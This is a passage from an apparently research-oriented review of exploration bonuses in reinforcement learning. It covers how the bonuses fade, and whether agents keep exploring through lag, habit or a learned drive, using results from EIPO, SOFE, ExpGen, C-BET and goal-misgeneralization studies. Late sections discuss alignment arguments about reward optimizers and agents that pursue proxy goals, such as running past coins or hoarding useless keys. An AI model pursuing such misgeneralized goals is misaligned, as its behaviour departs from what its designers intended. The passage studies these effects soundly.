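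Little in training pushed the fine-tuned agents to change, either. On DoorKey they were the slowest of the methods to find the task reward, and their reward was zero on every step until they found it. During that time, only PPO's small entropy term and errors in the critic moved the policy away from what it had learned. Their task scores were worse than the baseline's. So the agents with the most coverage after losing their intrinsic reward also had trouble finding the task reward.

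### Varying the size and decay of the bonus

Schäfer and colleagues changed the bonus and recorded the task return. They used Hallway and DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses between left and right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. On a 10 by 10 grid, only one of the 1,024 possible action sequences reaches it, for a return of 0.99.

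Each result is the average return over 100 evaluations spread across training, so it reflects how quickly the agent learned as well as its final performance. With a count bonus and A2C, an actor-critic policy-gradient method, the average in DeepSea was 0.99 at λ = 1, 0.47 at λ = 10 and 0.17 at λ = 100. In Hallway, with ten cells on either side of the goal, the averages at the same values of λ were 0.85, 0.32 and −0.09.

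In Hallway, the return also indicates how the agent moved. An episode lasts 20 steps, and each step spent moving right or standing still lowers the return by 0.01. An agent that reaches the goal in ten moves scores 0.85 if it then steps back and forth, and 0.80 if it keeps walking to the far end. Any episode in which the agent reaches the goal scores at least 0.80, so an average of −0.09 means that the agents at λ = 100 reached it in at most about one in nine evaluations. Their best single evaluation in every run scored exactly 0.80, the score for walking straight past the goal.

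These agents still received a sizable reward for exploring. After 100,000 episodes, the count bonus averages about 0.003 per cell if visits are evenly spread, but a weight of 100 raises this to 0.3 per step. A plot of the unweighted bonus would have looked saturated even though the weighted bonus still gave the agents a strong incentive to ignore the goal.

Schäfer and colleagues tried to vary the rate of decay by changing how much each visit added to the count, using values from 0.01 to 100 instead of 1. If the count starts at zero, this scales the bonus without changing the shape of its decay. With an increment of c, the bonus after n visits is 1/√(cn), which is the ordinary bonus multiplied by 1/√c. An increment of 0.01 therefore makes every bonus ten times as large, and an increment of 100 makes it a tenth as large.

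Their Hallway results for A2C with hashed counts, a version that groups states before counting them, fit this calculation closely.

| Increment per visit | Equivalent λ | Return with that increment | Return at the nearest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 (λ = 10) |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.82 | 0.79 (λ = 4) |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 (λ = 0.25) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 (λ = 0.1) |

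The match is less close for exact counts, where an increment of 0.1 gave −0.11, so the two versions may have handled the count differently. But for hashed counts, the results that seem to be about the speed of decay largely repeat the test of scale.

The test with ICM does vary the decay, by changing the learning rate of the prediction network, which determines how quickly the network's errors shrink. At rates of 10⁻⁷ or lower, the network barely learned, and A2C's average return was about zero in DeepSea and slightly negative in Hallway. A bonus that hardly fades can keep an agent from its task throughout a run. At 10⁻⁵, the return was 0.90 in DeepSea and 0.83 in Hallway. At 10⁻³, it rose to 0.96 in DeepSea but fell to 0.34 in Hallway, which suggests that the bonus in Hallway had vanished before the agents had explored enough. These returns don't show what happens to an agent that has learned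 both to explore and to do the task, and then loses the bonus.

Their separate task policy avoided much of the damage from a large bonus, as DEEP's did in its grid experiment. In Hallway at λ = 100, the A2C version of the two-policy method averaged 0.80, compared with −0.09 for ordinary A2C. The two-policy agent did worse when the bonus was very small, averaging 0.17 in Hallway at an increment of 100, compared with 0.67 for ordinary A2C.

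Exploration can still carry over into the task policy if the designer penalises differences between the task and exploration policies. Schäfer and colleagues tested such a penalty because large differences made the task policy's learning unstable. In DeepSea at λ = 10, the task policy averaged 0.93 without the penalty and 0.74 with it. When the exploration policy trained on the bonus alone, the penalised task policy averaged only 0.44. The penalty made almost no difference in Hallway, where they gave it much smaller weights.

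### Taking the bonus back

Another remedy keeps a single policy but designs the bonus so that no route gains from it overall. The classic version, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 1 at the dead end of the maze and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Entering the dead end then adds a reward of 0.9, and leaving it adds a penalty of −1. Discounted from the junction, the reward on the fourth move is worth 0.9³ × 0.9, or 0.656, and the penalty on the fifth is worth −0.9⁴, or −0.656. These cancel, so the detour still has its task return of 0.31 and the direct route still has 0.73. As long as Φ is zero when the episode ends, the added rewards cancel for any Φ and any route, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state.

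GRM aims to extend this guarantee to any intrinsic reward, including ones that depend on the agent's history, such as counts. An ordinary bonus can make the detour part of the best policy early in training but not later. If the bonus always cancels out, the detour is never part of the best policy, so an agent that still takes it can't be responding correctly to a remaining bonus. If the exit gives no reward, however, all routes are equally good, and an agent can visit the dead end forever and still satisfy the guarantee.

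The guarantee applies to the best policy, and a finite training run may end far from it. A bonus of this kind helps exploration only because the agent hasn't yet learned that it cancels out. It would not change the choices of a planner with a complete map of the maze.

A small calculation shows how this can leave a habit behind. In the square just before the dead end, the agent chooses between stepping in and turning back. If the critic starts by valuing every square at zero, the first step in has an advantage of 0.9, because the agent gains 0.9 and the critic predicts no loss afterwards. If the critic then corrects a tenth of its error on each visit to the dead end, the advantage shrinks by 10% per visit as the critic learns about the penalty for leaving, and takes about seven visits to halve.

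These advantages sum to 9 over all visits. With a policy step size of 0.1 and even odds at the start, this raises the probability of stepping in from 50% to about 67%, if the critic's estimate for the preceding square stays near zero. By then the critic has learned the penalty, and the shaping reward no longer pushes the policy either way. The best policy has not changed, but only the task reward can undo the preference, as slowly as it would any other learned preference.

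The MiniGrid results are consistent with this. The divergences with GRM would have been small if both the GRM agents and the baseline had come close to the task's best policy within a run, but they ranged from 0.32 to 0.79. Adding GRM increased the divergence in seven of the twelve comparisons in the table and reduced it in five. These numbers are hard to interpret because the baseline was imperfect, but the agents' behaviour was also mixed. On the small DoorKey map, GRM agents with the count bonus explored less at first and later took a more direct route to the key. On FourRooms, they hardly visited the area around the goal. They solved the large DoorKey map in six of ten runs, compared with four for agents with the count bonus alone, but they solved RedBlueDoors in only seven of ten runs, while the count-only agents solved it in all ten.

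Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that policies with the theoretical guarantee still deviated from the baseline in short training runs. They also mention policy-invariant explicit shaping, which shrinks the added reward so that the agent is optimizing only the original task by the end of training. Both guarantees apply to the objective, so if the shaping reward reaches zero only near the end, the policy has little time to adapt.

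### Turning the bonus down

Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the bonus according to how much it reduces the task reward an agent earns. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), maximises the combined reward under the constraint that the resulting policy must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. That maximum isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward and uses it for comparison.

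A multiplier α, which can't be negative, enforces the constraint. The exploring policy trains on the reward

(1 + α) · r_task + λ · r_int

so the bonus's weight relative to the task reward is λ/(1 + α). When the exploring policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. When it earns more, α falls. At α = 9, the bonus has a tenth of its original influence, and at α = 99 a hundredth.

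If the dead end in the maze still has a bonus of 1, and the exploring policy takes the detour while the task policy goes straight to the exit, their task returns differ by about 0.42. If each adjustment adds that difference to α, two adjustments bring α to about 0.83. The bonus then has a weight of 0.55 relative to the exit's reward, just below the 0.57 at which the detour stops being worthwhile. EIPO can therefore end the incentive to explore long before the bonus runs out.

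Chen and colleagues report that EIPO matched the better of the two standard methods in both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond* and produced consistent gains across 61 Atari games. These results are good evidence for adjusting the bonus automatically. But we can't tell from game scores whether the bonus's influence fell before the agent stopped exploring or whether some exploration remained afterwards.

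EIPO changes the reward, so the policy still has to unlearn what it learned from the earlier reward. A larger α may speed this up by also multiplying the task reward, though normalising the advantages would remove much of that effect. The algorithm alternates between improving the exploring policy and the task policy, and switches when the current one stops making progress. Adjustments to α are delayed because they happen only after a stage of improving the exploring policy ends. Chen and colleagues tried switching at every iteration, which made performance worse.

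Exploration also affects the task policy. Each policy learns from the other's experience so that training needs less data, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move too far from the policy that collected the data. Suppose the exploring policy turns right at the junction 5% of the time and the clipping threshold is 20%. The task policy then has no incentive to raise its own probability of turning right above 6%, however much better that turn is. It can go further only after the exploring policy also turns right more often, so the two have to leave the old route in small steps.

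If neither policy has found any task reward, they are equally good at the task and nothing pushes α up. The bonus then keeps its full weight, as it should while the agent still needs to explore. The constraint also allows any exploration that doesn't reduce task reward. Among policies that do the task equally well, EIPO's objective is highest for the one that collects the most bonus. An agent that has already collected every point it can reach in *Montezuma's Revenge* could keep jumping over skulls without violating the constraint.

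## Policies that still explore with their weights frozen

After training stops and the bonus is no longer computed, the agent can still explore if its network has a record of where it has been, because training may have taught the network to act on that record. In the T-shaped maze, two extra inputs would be enough, one for each arm, each switching on when the agent enters its arm. During training, while the dead end carries a large bonus, going left earns more reward as long as the left input is off, and going right earns more once it is on. The updates strengthen the connections from these inputs to the actions until the network chooses its turn from the inputs alone.

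In this one maze, an agent that has learned a fixed order of left and then right behaves the same as one that has learned a general rule of entering whichever arm it hasn't yet visited. To tell them apart, an experimenter can freeze the policy and then either move the agent somewhere unfamiliar or give it a false record of where it has been.

### Giving the policy its own visit counts

SOFE, the method in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, gives the policy the record directly by adding visit counts to the observation, as a second map in which each cell holds its count. A learning system with a count bonus already stores these counts to compute the reward.

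The purpose was to make the reward stationary. At the dead end, an ordinary policy gets the same observation on the first visit and on the hundredth, although the count bonus has fallen in between. With the counts included, these are two different states, and each always gives the same reward. The counts also change by a fixed rule, in which entering a cell raises its count by one and leaves the others unchanged. The reward then depends only on things the policy can observe, as the standard convergence results for reinforcement learning require.

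SOFE's drawback is a much larger set of states. The T-shaped maze has 12 squares, so even a simple record of which squares the agent has visited has 4,096 possible patterns, though the agent could produce only some of them. SOFE relies on the hypothesis that neural networks generalise across many related states more easily than they adapt to a changing reward.

The researchers first tested this without any task reward, in three mazes of 32 by 32 cells. Agents that received the counts as input generally covered more of the maze than agents that trained on the same bonus without them. The same was true in a larger 3D world with lava, water and jump pads, where the system counted visits on a 24-by-24 grid. In a maze with a goal 75 moves away, three of the algorithms came close to the best possible score only when they received the counts. One of the three used an LSTM, a common type of network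 memory, so it could in principle have learned to count visits itself.

The advantage was less consistent in DeepSea, the grid that Schäfer and colleagues used for their two-policy method. On the largest version, 30 by 30, SOFE with DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) averaged 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the best two-policy agent. But with A2C, SOFE scored lower than the two-policy method on four of the five grid sizes.

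The researchers tested exploration in unfamiliar places using HM3D, a collection of 1,000 photorealistic 3D scans of apartments. They trained agents on the E3B bonus for 10 million steps, then measured coverage in 100 scenes held out of training. E3B's equivalent of the visit counts is a matrix summarising the features seen so far in the episode. Agents that received this matrix covered more of the new scenes than ordinary E3B agents did. The paper plots the result but does not give the size of the difference in the text.

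A policy that had only memorised routes through the training apartments would have little chance of covering new apartments well. The E3B bonus would have been high in the new apartments, but it couldn't have guided a policy whose weights were frozen.

### One unvisited cell

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* reports a more direct test in its appendix. The researchers took PPO agents that had finished training on episodic exploration in a maze and gave them false visit counts, which marked every cell as visited except one that the agents had not reached in that episode. The agents headed for that cell. The paper describes this as evidence that they identify unvisited states as goals by themselves.

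This is some of the best evidence that exploration can persist as a rule in the weights. An agent following a fixed tour of the maze would ignore the counts and reach the marked cell only by luck or near the end of the tour. In training, an agent would see an almost completely visited map only late in an episode, after visiting the cells itself, but the agents could still use the counts here from the first step.

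The evidence consists of drawings of the agents' paths. A few selected paths can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. The paper gives no success rate, average path length or comparison with agents that received accurate counts. It describes the test as an evaluation of pre-trained agents, which usually means that the weights stay fixed, but it doesn't explicitly confirm this.

The paper also lacks the reverse test, in which the counts mark every cell as visited. An agent whose exploration depends entirely on unvisited cells would then have no cell to head for. If it still toured the maze, some of its exploration would have to be independent of the counts. The result would need careful interpretation, because an agent trained with a first-visit bonus earns nothing once every cell has been visited. Training therefore gives little guidance for such a map, and the agent's behaviour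 there could be almost anything.

SOFE can also let a policy detect saturation. If the counts cover all of training, a saturated bonus appears in the input as a map of large numbers, and the policy can learn to act differently on such a map than on a map of zeros. An agent with a task reward could therefore learn to stop exploring when the counts are high, and it would still do so with frozen weights. If someone then cleared the counts, the agent would presumably start exploring again without any reward or further training.

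### Remembering instead of counting

Most systems don give the policy a map of where it has been, but a network with memory can build its own record. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) gave their exploring agents a GRU, a small recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained the agents in ProcGen, a suite of 16 games with software-generated levels, and tested them on new levels without further training.

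Giving an agent memory isn't enough to make it learn a general rule for exploring. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and the goal from it. It reached the goal in 85% of attempts in those mazes, but did about as well as a random agent in new ones. According to them, such an agent can find the walls by bumping into them, identify which training maze it is in, and follow the memorised solution.

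They got a very different result when they rewarded exploration instead. Their reward compares each image with earlier images from the same episode:

r = log ‖x_t − x_k‖

Here x_t is a shrunken version of the current image and x_k is the k-th most similar earlier one. The reward is high when the screen looks unlike anything the agent has seen in the current episode.

The researchers trained separate agents on this reward and on the task reward, then measured how much each score dropped on new levels. The table shows the drop after training on 200 levels.

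| Game | Agents trained to explore | Agents trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the task agents had no memory, but Zisselman and colleagues report that adding memory made those agents generalise even worse. They also compared the exploring agents with a wall-following strategy and found that training performance was close to the best possible. A small drop therefore means the agents explored new mazes nearly as thoroughly as familiar ones. This is stronger evidence than the SOFE paths because it comes from measurements on many unseen levels.

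Their explanation is that a maze has one goal, which could be in many places. A policy trained to reach the goal stores where the goals were in the training mazes. A policy trained to explore doesn't need this information, so it has less to memorise.

As an unintended side effect, the exploring agents learned to avoid ending the episode, because the intrinsic reward stops when it ends. In the example path that Zisselman and colleagues show, the agent visits every reachable square of a maze but stays away from the goal. Freezing the weights would preserve this avoidance along with the exploration. A researcher who then tested the agent on the task might see it explore thoroughly but never succeed, even though it no longer received the intrinsic reward that taught it this avoidance.

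The full system, ExpGen, uses such a frozen explorer. It trains ten policies on the task reward and compares their choices at test time. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a short, random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of them agree again. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the best earlier method. LEEP essentially acts at random when its policies disagree, so the improvement suggests that the frozen policy explores in a more directed way than random movement. At its best setting, a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards did better than plain PPO but worse than ExpGen.

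The exploration reward for these agents returned at the start of every episode, so it did not fade over the course of training. The agents show that exploration can continue without reward. They don't show whether a policy would still learn to explore, or retain what it had learned, if its reward ran out during training.

### When the reward vanishes before the weights are frozen

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, came closer to testing this by training agents on intrinsic reward alone and then placing them in new environments without further training.

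Their own method, C-BET, pays for rare states and for rare changes to the environment:

r = 1/(N(s') + N(c))

where N(s') counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen the same change, such as a door opening. To keep the reward alive, the system resets each count to zero with a probability of 0.001 at every step. Suppose a state and a change each come up in 10% of steps. With resets, their counts average about 100, for a reward of about 0.005. Without resets, both counts reach five million by the end of a 50-million-step run, and the reward is 0.0000001.

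The resets come at random times because clearing the counts at the start of each episode would leave the agent no reason to try what it skipped in earlier episodes, which is the weakness of episodic bonuses. Random resets usually keep some record of those episodes.

Parisi and colleagues compared C-BET with RND, RIDE, a count bonus and a prediction-error reward they call Curiosity. They trained the agents in three MiniGrid environments and tested them in ten, seven of them new. During training, the rewards for RND, RIDE and Curiosity fell quickly. The researchers explain that MiniGrid is simple and predictable, so the models behind these rewards learned it before the policies had time to explore. The fall in RIDE's reward is less expected, since RIDE has no lifetime novelty term. Its learned features may have changed during training so that successive states looked more alike.

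In the test, the C-BET agents picked up, dropped and opened things in all ten environments and often reached the goal, though no one had rewarded them for reaching it. The count agents did well mainly in familiar environments. The agents trained with RND, RIDE and Curiosity behaved almost like random agents. In another test, with realistic indoor scenes, each agent trained in one apartment and then had 500 steps to explore each of seven new scenes. C-BET visited more than twice as many distinct states as any other agent.

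### Forgotten, or never learned?

The other agents may never have learned to explore, rather than having stopped when their rewards ran out. Parisi and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that the reward vanished too early for the policy to learn from it.

A separate experiment tested the effect of resets by training agents in a simple environment of connected rooms. A second version contained a ball that changes colour at random whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. The table gives the average success rate over the ten test environments and the entropy of the trained policy's actions, on a scale where 1 means uniformly random.

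| Training environment | Reward | Success with resets | Success without resets | Entropy with resets | Entropy without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | C-BET | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | Count | 9.7% | 5.9% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Rooms and noisy ball | C-BET | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Rooms and noisy ball | Count | 17.9% | 4.0% | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Without resets, the policies ended up choosing their actions almost at random, so in this case the loss of reward clearly coincided with a lack of directed exploration. The final policies don't show whether the networks never learned anything and stayed close to random, or learned to explore and then drifted back to random choices under an entropy term once the reward vanished.

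All of these runs had an entropy term, and a short calculation suggests that it could have mattered. The system multiplied the C-BET reward by 0.005 and the entropy term by 0.0005. Once the two counts add up to 1,000, the scaled reward is 0.000005 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving that reward forever adds up to only 0.0005, about the same as the push that the entropy term gives to the less likely of two actions when their logits differ by 1. As the counts keep growing, the entropy term increasingly dominates the reward, so any learned exploration would probably have started to decline.

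The training records suggest that most of the agents never learned to explore. Parisi and colleagues tracked how many different interactions the agents had per episode, and only C-BET's count increased in all the training environments. If the others had learned to explore and then forgotten, their counts should have risen and then fallen. A better test would save each policy when its intrinsic reward is highest and again after the reward has vanished, then compare the two frozen copies in the same new environments. If the early copy explored and the late one didn't, we would know that the agent had lost the behaviour.

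Saturation can't fully explain why the weaker agents did worse. The count agents still generalised less well than C-BET when they had resets too, so what an agent is rewarded for also matters. In many of the indoor scenes, the comparison agents did worse than a random policy. An agent that had learned nothing should roughly match a random one, so some of these agents had probably learned habits that didn't suit the new rooms.

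Training with a noisy ball nearly doubled the success rate of the count agents with resets, although the ball made their training environment harder to learn from. Agents trained without the ball used 29% of their actions on toggling doors, because little else in those rooms was worth doing. With the ball, they used the "drop" action more, toggling fell to 7%, and they moved forward more often. They did better on the tests because their habits changed how often they used each action, which requires no memory of where they had been. Transfer to a new environment is therefore weaker evidence for a general exploration rule when a preference for walking forward would also raise the score.

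One result suggests that useful exploration can continue despite a declining reward. When C-BET agents trained without resets in the three more varied environments, their reward still declined, but their policies transferred well to all the test environments. When agents trained only on DoorKey, where the states are similar and changes are rare, the reward declined much more and the policies transferred significantly worse. Variety may have kept the reward useful for long enough to train the policy. This result comes closer to testing exploration after saturation than most of the experiments with curious agents, although the reward had probably not reached zero in the varied environments.

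Parisi and colleagues then built the frozen explorer into agents that had a task. The new policy adds two sets of logits, a fixed set from the exploration network and a trainable set for the task:

π = softmax(f_task + f_explore)

If the exploration network favours one of two actions by 3, the task network has to learn a difference of 3 in the other direction before the agent is indifferent between them. The designer deliberately made this leftover exploration permanent, and the agent overcomes it only when the task network learns from the task reward to cancel it. The leftover exploration usually helped, and C-BET agents began with nearly optimal policies in most of the test environments. The researchers suggest shrinking the exploration term over time if it conflicts with the task.

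### Exploration learned from the task reward

A frozen policy can explore even if it was never trained on an intrinsic reward. Suppose the exit of the T-shaped maze is at the end of a random arm in each episode. An agent with memory does best by trying one arm and, if it finds a dead end, trying the other. It visits the dead end in half of all episodes, even if it has only ever been rewarded for reaching the exit. If the exit stays in the same arm for ten episodes before moving, and the agent's memory lasts that long, it needs to search only in the first episode.

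Rentschler and Roberts (2025) studied this second case in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. Earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning, including Duan and colleagues' RL² system, had shown that a recurrent policy trained across many related tasks can learn to explore from task reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts wanted to find out which conditions were necessary for this.

The simplest task uses three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The chances stay the same for a block of episodes, n on average, and then change. The agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a text-like record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its weights don't change during testing, so it can learn about the current machines only from this record.

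On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge of the machines, the agent scored 0.70 when the machines stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that acts on a random guess drawn from its current beliefs, scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to 0.51 when the machines stayed the same for 10 episodes, 0.33 for 3, and 0.04 when they changed after every episode. Shortening the agent's memory also lowered its score, to 0.55 with a record of 64 tokens (the units in which the model reads its input) and −0.05 with 32.

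The results were similar in Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes and a goal, where the reward is larger if the agent arrives sooner. The score was 0.67 with long blocks and the longest memory, and about zero if either the blocks or the memory was short enough. Over repeated episodes on one grid, the agents at first spent 85% of their steps on the starting square and the one next to it. Later they ranged further, and eventually kept mainly to the paths leading to the goal.

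Unlike the ExpGen explorer, which keeps exploring until the episode ends, an agent trained on task reward has no reason to explore after finding what it needs. In the slot-machine task, such an agent's choices became more predictable as its record grew, even though its weights didn't change and it had no bonus that could fade. To a researcher watching it explore less and less over a block, this would look just like curiosity saturating.

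Rentschler and Roberts expected the agent to need a third condition, training that gives it credit for rewards in later episodes. When they removed this credit by setting the discount factor between episodes to zero, the slot-machine agent explored as well as before, and the Frozen Lake score dropped only to 0.41. They suggest that the agent's value estimates vary unpredictably when it has little experience, so choosing the action with the highest estimate works much like Thompson sampling. If so, some of what looks like a search for information is closer to randomness that occurs when exploring is useful.

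The control has limitations. Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration mainly by reward, which also depends on how well the agent uses what it finds. They trained the agent on data from uniformly random actions and filled its record with random experience before each test, so it didn't have to discover everything itself. The agent also receives past rewards as input, unlike most policies trained on a bonus, so a change in the task reward can alter its behaviour at once even though its weights are frozen.

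### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Exploration that continues after the bonus has gone isn't residual if the task itself calls for it. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compared tasks that differ in whether they call for exploration. They trained six kinds of network, one without memory, using the E3B bonus, the NovelD bonus or no bonus, and ran each combination ten times. The bonus affects only training. The network doesn't receive it as input, and the researchers measured the task success of saved policies without updating them.

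In the TinyReproduce task, the agent watches a sequence of ten symbols and then has to repeat it backwards, and a mistake ends the episode. The agent's actions while watching don't affect what it sees, so a bonus based on observations is the same for every action. During the reply, a correct answer keeps the episode going and can only add to the bonus. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to depart from the best policy for the task. In the experiment, neither bonus changed any network's success rate by more than 0.08.

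Malegaonkar and colleagues prove a related theorem, which gives two conditions under which an agent is optimal if it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They describe the reward with an automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states as events occur and gives rewards accordingly. The first condition is that any automaton that reproduces the task's return must also keep track of everything the agent needs to remember. The second is that the immediate reward must already rank the actions well enough that no shaping term could improve on it. The theorem fits the version of TinyReproduce that rewards each correct symbol. However, it applies to planning and doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the optimal policy. Three of the six networks almost never reproduced the sequence, with or without a bonus.

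In other tasks, E3B and NovelD may change which policy is best, because neither is potential-based. Some results suggest that these bonuses can conflict with the task reward. In MysteryPath, the agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid and goes back to the start whenever it steps off. With an extra reward for progress along the path, a network called RetNet succeeded in 75% of episodes without an exploration bonus and in 61% with E3B.

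When the agent was rewarded only for reaching the end of the path, the same bonus raised RetNet's success rate from 16% to 56% and that of another network, GatedDeltaNet, from 17% to 63%. A GRU improved only from 14% to 18%, and the network without memory fell from 6% to zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus can lead the agent to the relevant experience, but that the agent needs memory to use what it finds.

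Another version of MysteryPath gave a small penalty for each step off the path. A perfect agent would never incur this penalty once it knew the path, and the researchers treat the best policy as unchanged. Without a bonus, every network learned to stay on safe squares until time ran out, and none reached the goal during testing. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet stepped off the path about seven times per episode and succeeded in 63% of the runs' final tests. The GRU explored more, stepping off 14 times per episode, but succeeded in only 22%.

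MysteryPath has a new path in every episode, so even a fully trained agent has to test unknown squares and remember the results. If the researchers had removed the bonus late in training and the agents had kept testing squares, they would only have been doing the task. Detecting exploration that continues after it stops being useful would require a task in which searching no longer helps, such as the T-shaped maze with its exit always on the right.

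## Telling a lag, a habit and a drive apart

Suppose the exit of the T-shaped maze is always on the right, the bonus at the dead end has reached zero, and a trained agent still looks into the left arm before it leaves. If behaviour follows reward, the detour is a lag and further training will remove it. But the detour could also be a habit, a left turn that this particular junction triggers, or a learned drive, in which case the agent would look into unvisited corridors in any maze.

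### The argument that it is only a delay

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defends the assumption in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, to favour reward-tracking policies over time. Lukas Finnveden adds in another comment that an agent is less likely to settle on some other target if the reward keeps deviating from that target, even slightly.

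An exploration bonus can shrink while novelty within an episode stays the same. If the bonus is 1/n, where n is the number of episodes in which the agent has entered the arm, the first visit earns 1 and the thousandth earns 0.001, although the arm is equally unvisited at the start of both episodes. Each visit also delays the exit's reward, so an agent that has stopped exploring the arm scores better than one that still explores it. This argument is strongest for a policy that receives its lifetime visit counts as an input, because the network can then learn that high counts come with no reward.

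Alex Turner, who wrote the essay, doubts that training usually produces reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The exploring equivalent would choose a rewarded visit to a familiar corridor over an unrewarded visit to a new one. Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

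*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates the same problem with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The training reward depends only on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and a network that maximises light both press as often as they can, so they earn the same score. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects networks by their behaviour, and both networks behave identically.

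Early in training, an unvisited corridor is like the button and the bonus is like the lamp, so saturation is like disconnecting the lamp. An agent disposed to press the button will keep pressing it until training makes pressing worse than not pressing. A task reward can do this, because a detour into the corridor delays that reward. Without a task reward, neither choice earns a reward and the expected policy gradient is zero, so Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect the detour to disappear.

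### Fixed routes and useless keys

A policy that receives only its current position can implement a habit by storing just a turn for each junction. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to memorise simple action sequences when their training environments lack variety. So when an agent trained in a single maze keeps taking a detour, a habit is the more likely explanation.

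With more varied training, an agent can learn a rule that it applies in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in the game CoinRun on levels where a coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

Another of their experiments is closer to leftover exploration. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and fetching them only delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the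 keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

An agent with a drive for novelty would seek out new corridors much as this agent collected keys. But the keys were visible on the screen, while a corridor's novelty depends on where the agent has been, so a drive for novelty also requires memory or a record of visits. The experiment shows that a policy can pursue something beyond its usefulness when the environment changes. The chests kept their full reward throughout, though, so it doesn't test what happens when the reward fades during training.

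A fading reward might correct the policy, because it supplies the kind of experience that the CoinRun agents lacked. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in only 2% of levels went for the coin far more reliably. On those levels, however, they received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for ignoring it, whereas after saturation an agent with no task reward receives nothing whether or not it enters an unvisited corridor.

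*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives that treat such corrective levels differently: the average reward over all levels, and the worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper shows theoretically that an agent can still pursue the wrong goal after approximately optimising the average, but not after approximately minimising the worst-case regret. For example, if the coin is away from the end in one level out of a hundred, ignoring it lowers the average reward by 1% but loses all the reward on that level. In the paper's grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

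For the maze agent, a useless detour has a regret of about 0.42 at the junction when the exit's reward is 1. When the exit's reward is 0, every policy has zero regret, so this method cannot remove the detour either.

### Making the food worthless

Psychologists can test whether an action depends on the current value of its reward. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then devalued the pellets by pairing them with illness. The rats pressed less afterwards.

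In such tests, the lever delivers no food. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain that this prevents the animal from learning the food's new value during the test. A rat can then respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. Psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed if it presses less and habitual if it keeps pressing as before.

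Daw and colleagues link these outcomes to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A tree-search system works out what each action leads to and what that result is worth now. A caching system stores a single value for each action, as a Q-table does. That value stays high after the food becomes worthless, until the animal presses the lever again and experiences the result.

Moderately trained rats usually work less for a food once it has been devalued, while rats trained extensively on one lever and one food often keep pressing. Yet rats trained extensively on two actions for two different foods still work less for the devalued one. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses either tree search or caching, depending on which gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, but each step adds error. Caching needs more experience but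 avoids that error, so it takes over after long practice at a simple task.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) point out in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that the same shift has been hard to produce in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers in earlier experiments mistook incomplete devaluation for habit. The participants ate one of two snacks until they were full, but they may still have wanted to earn more of it for later.

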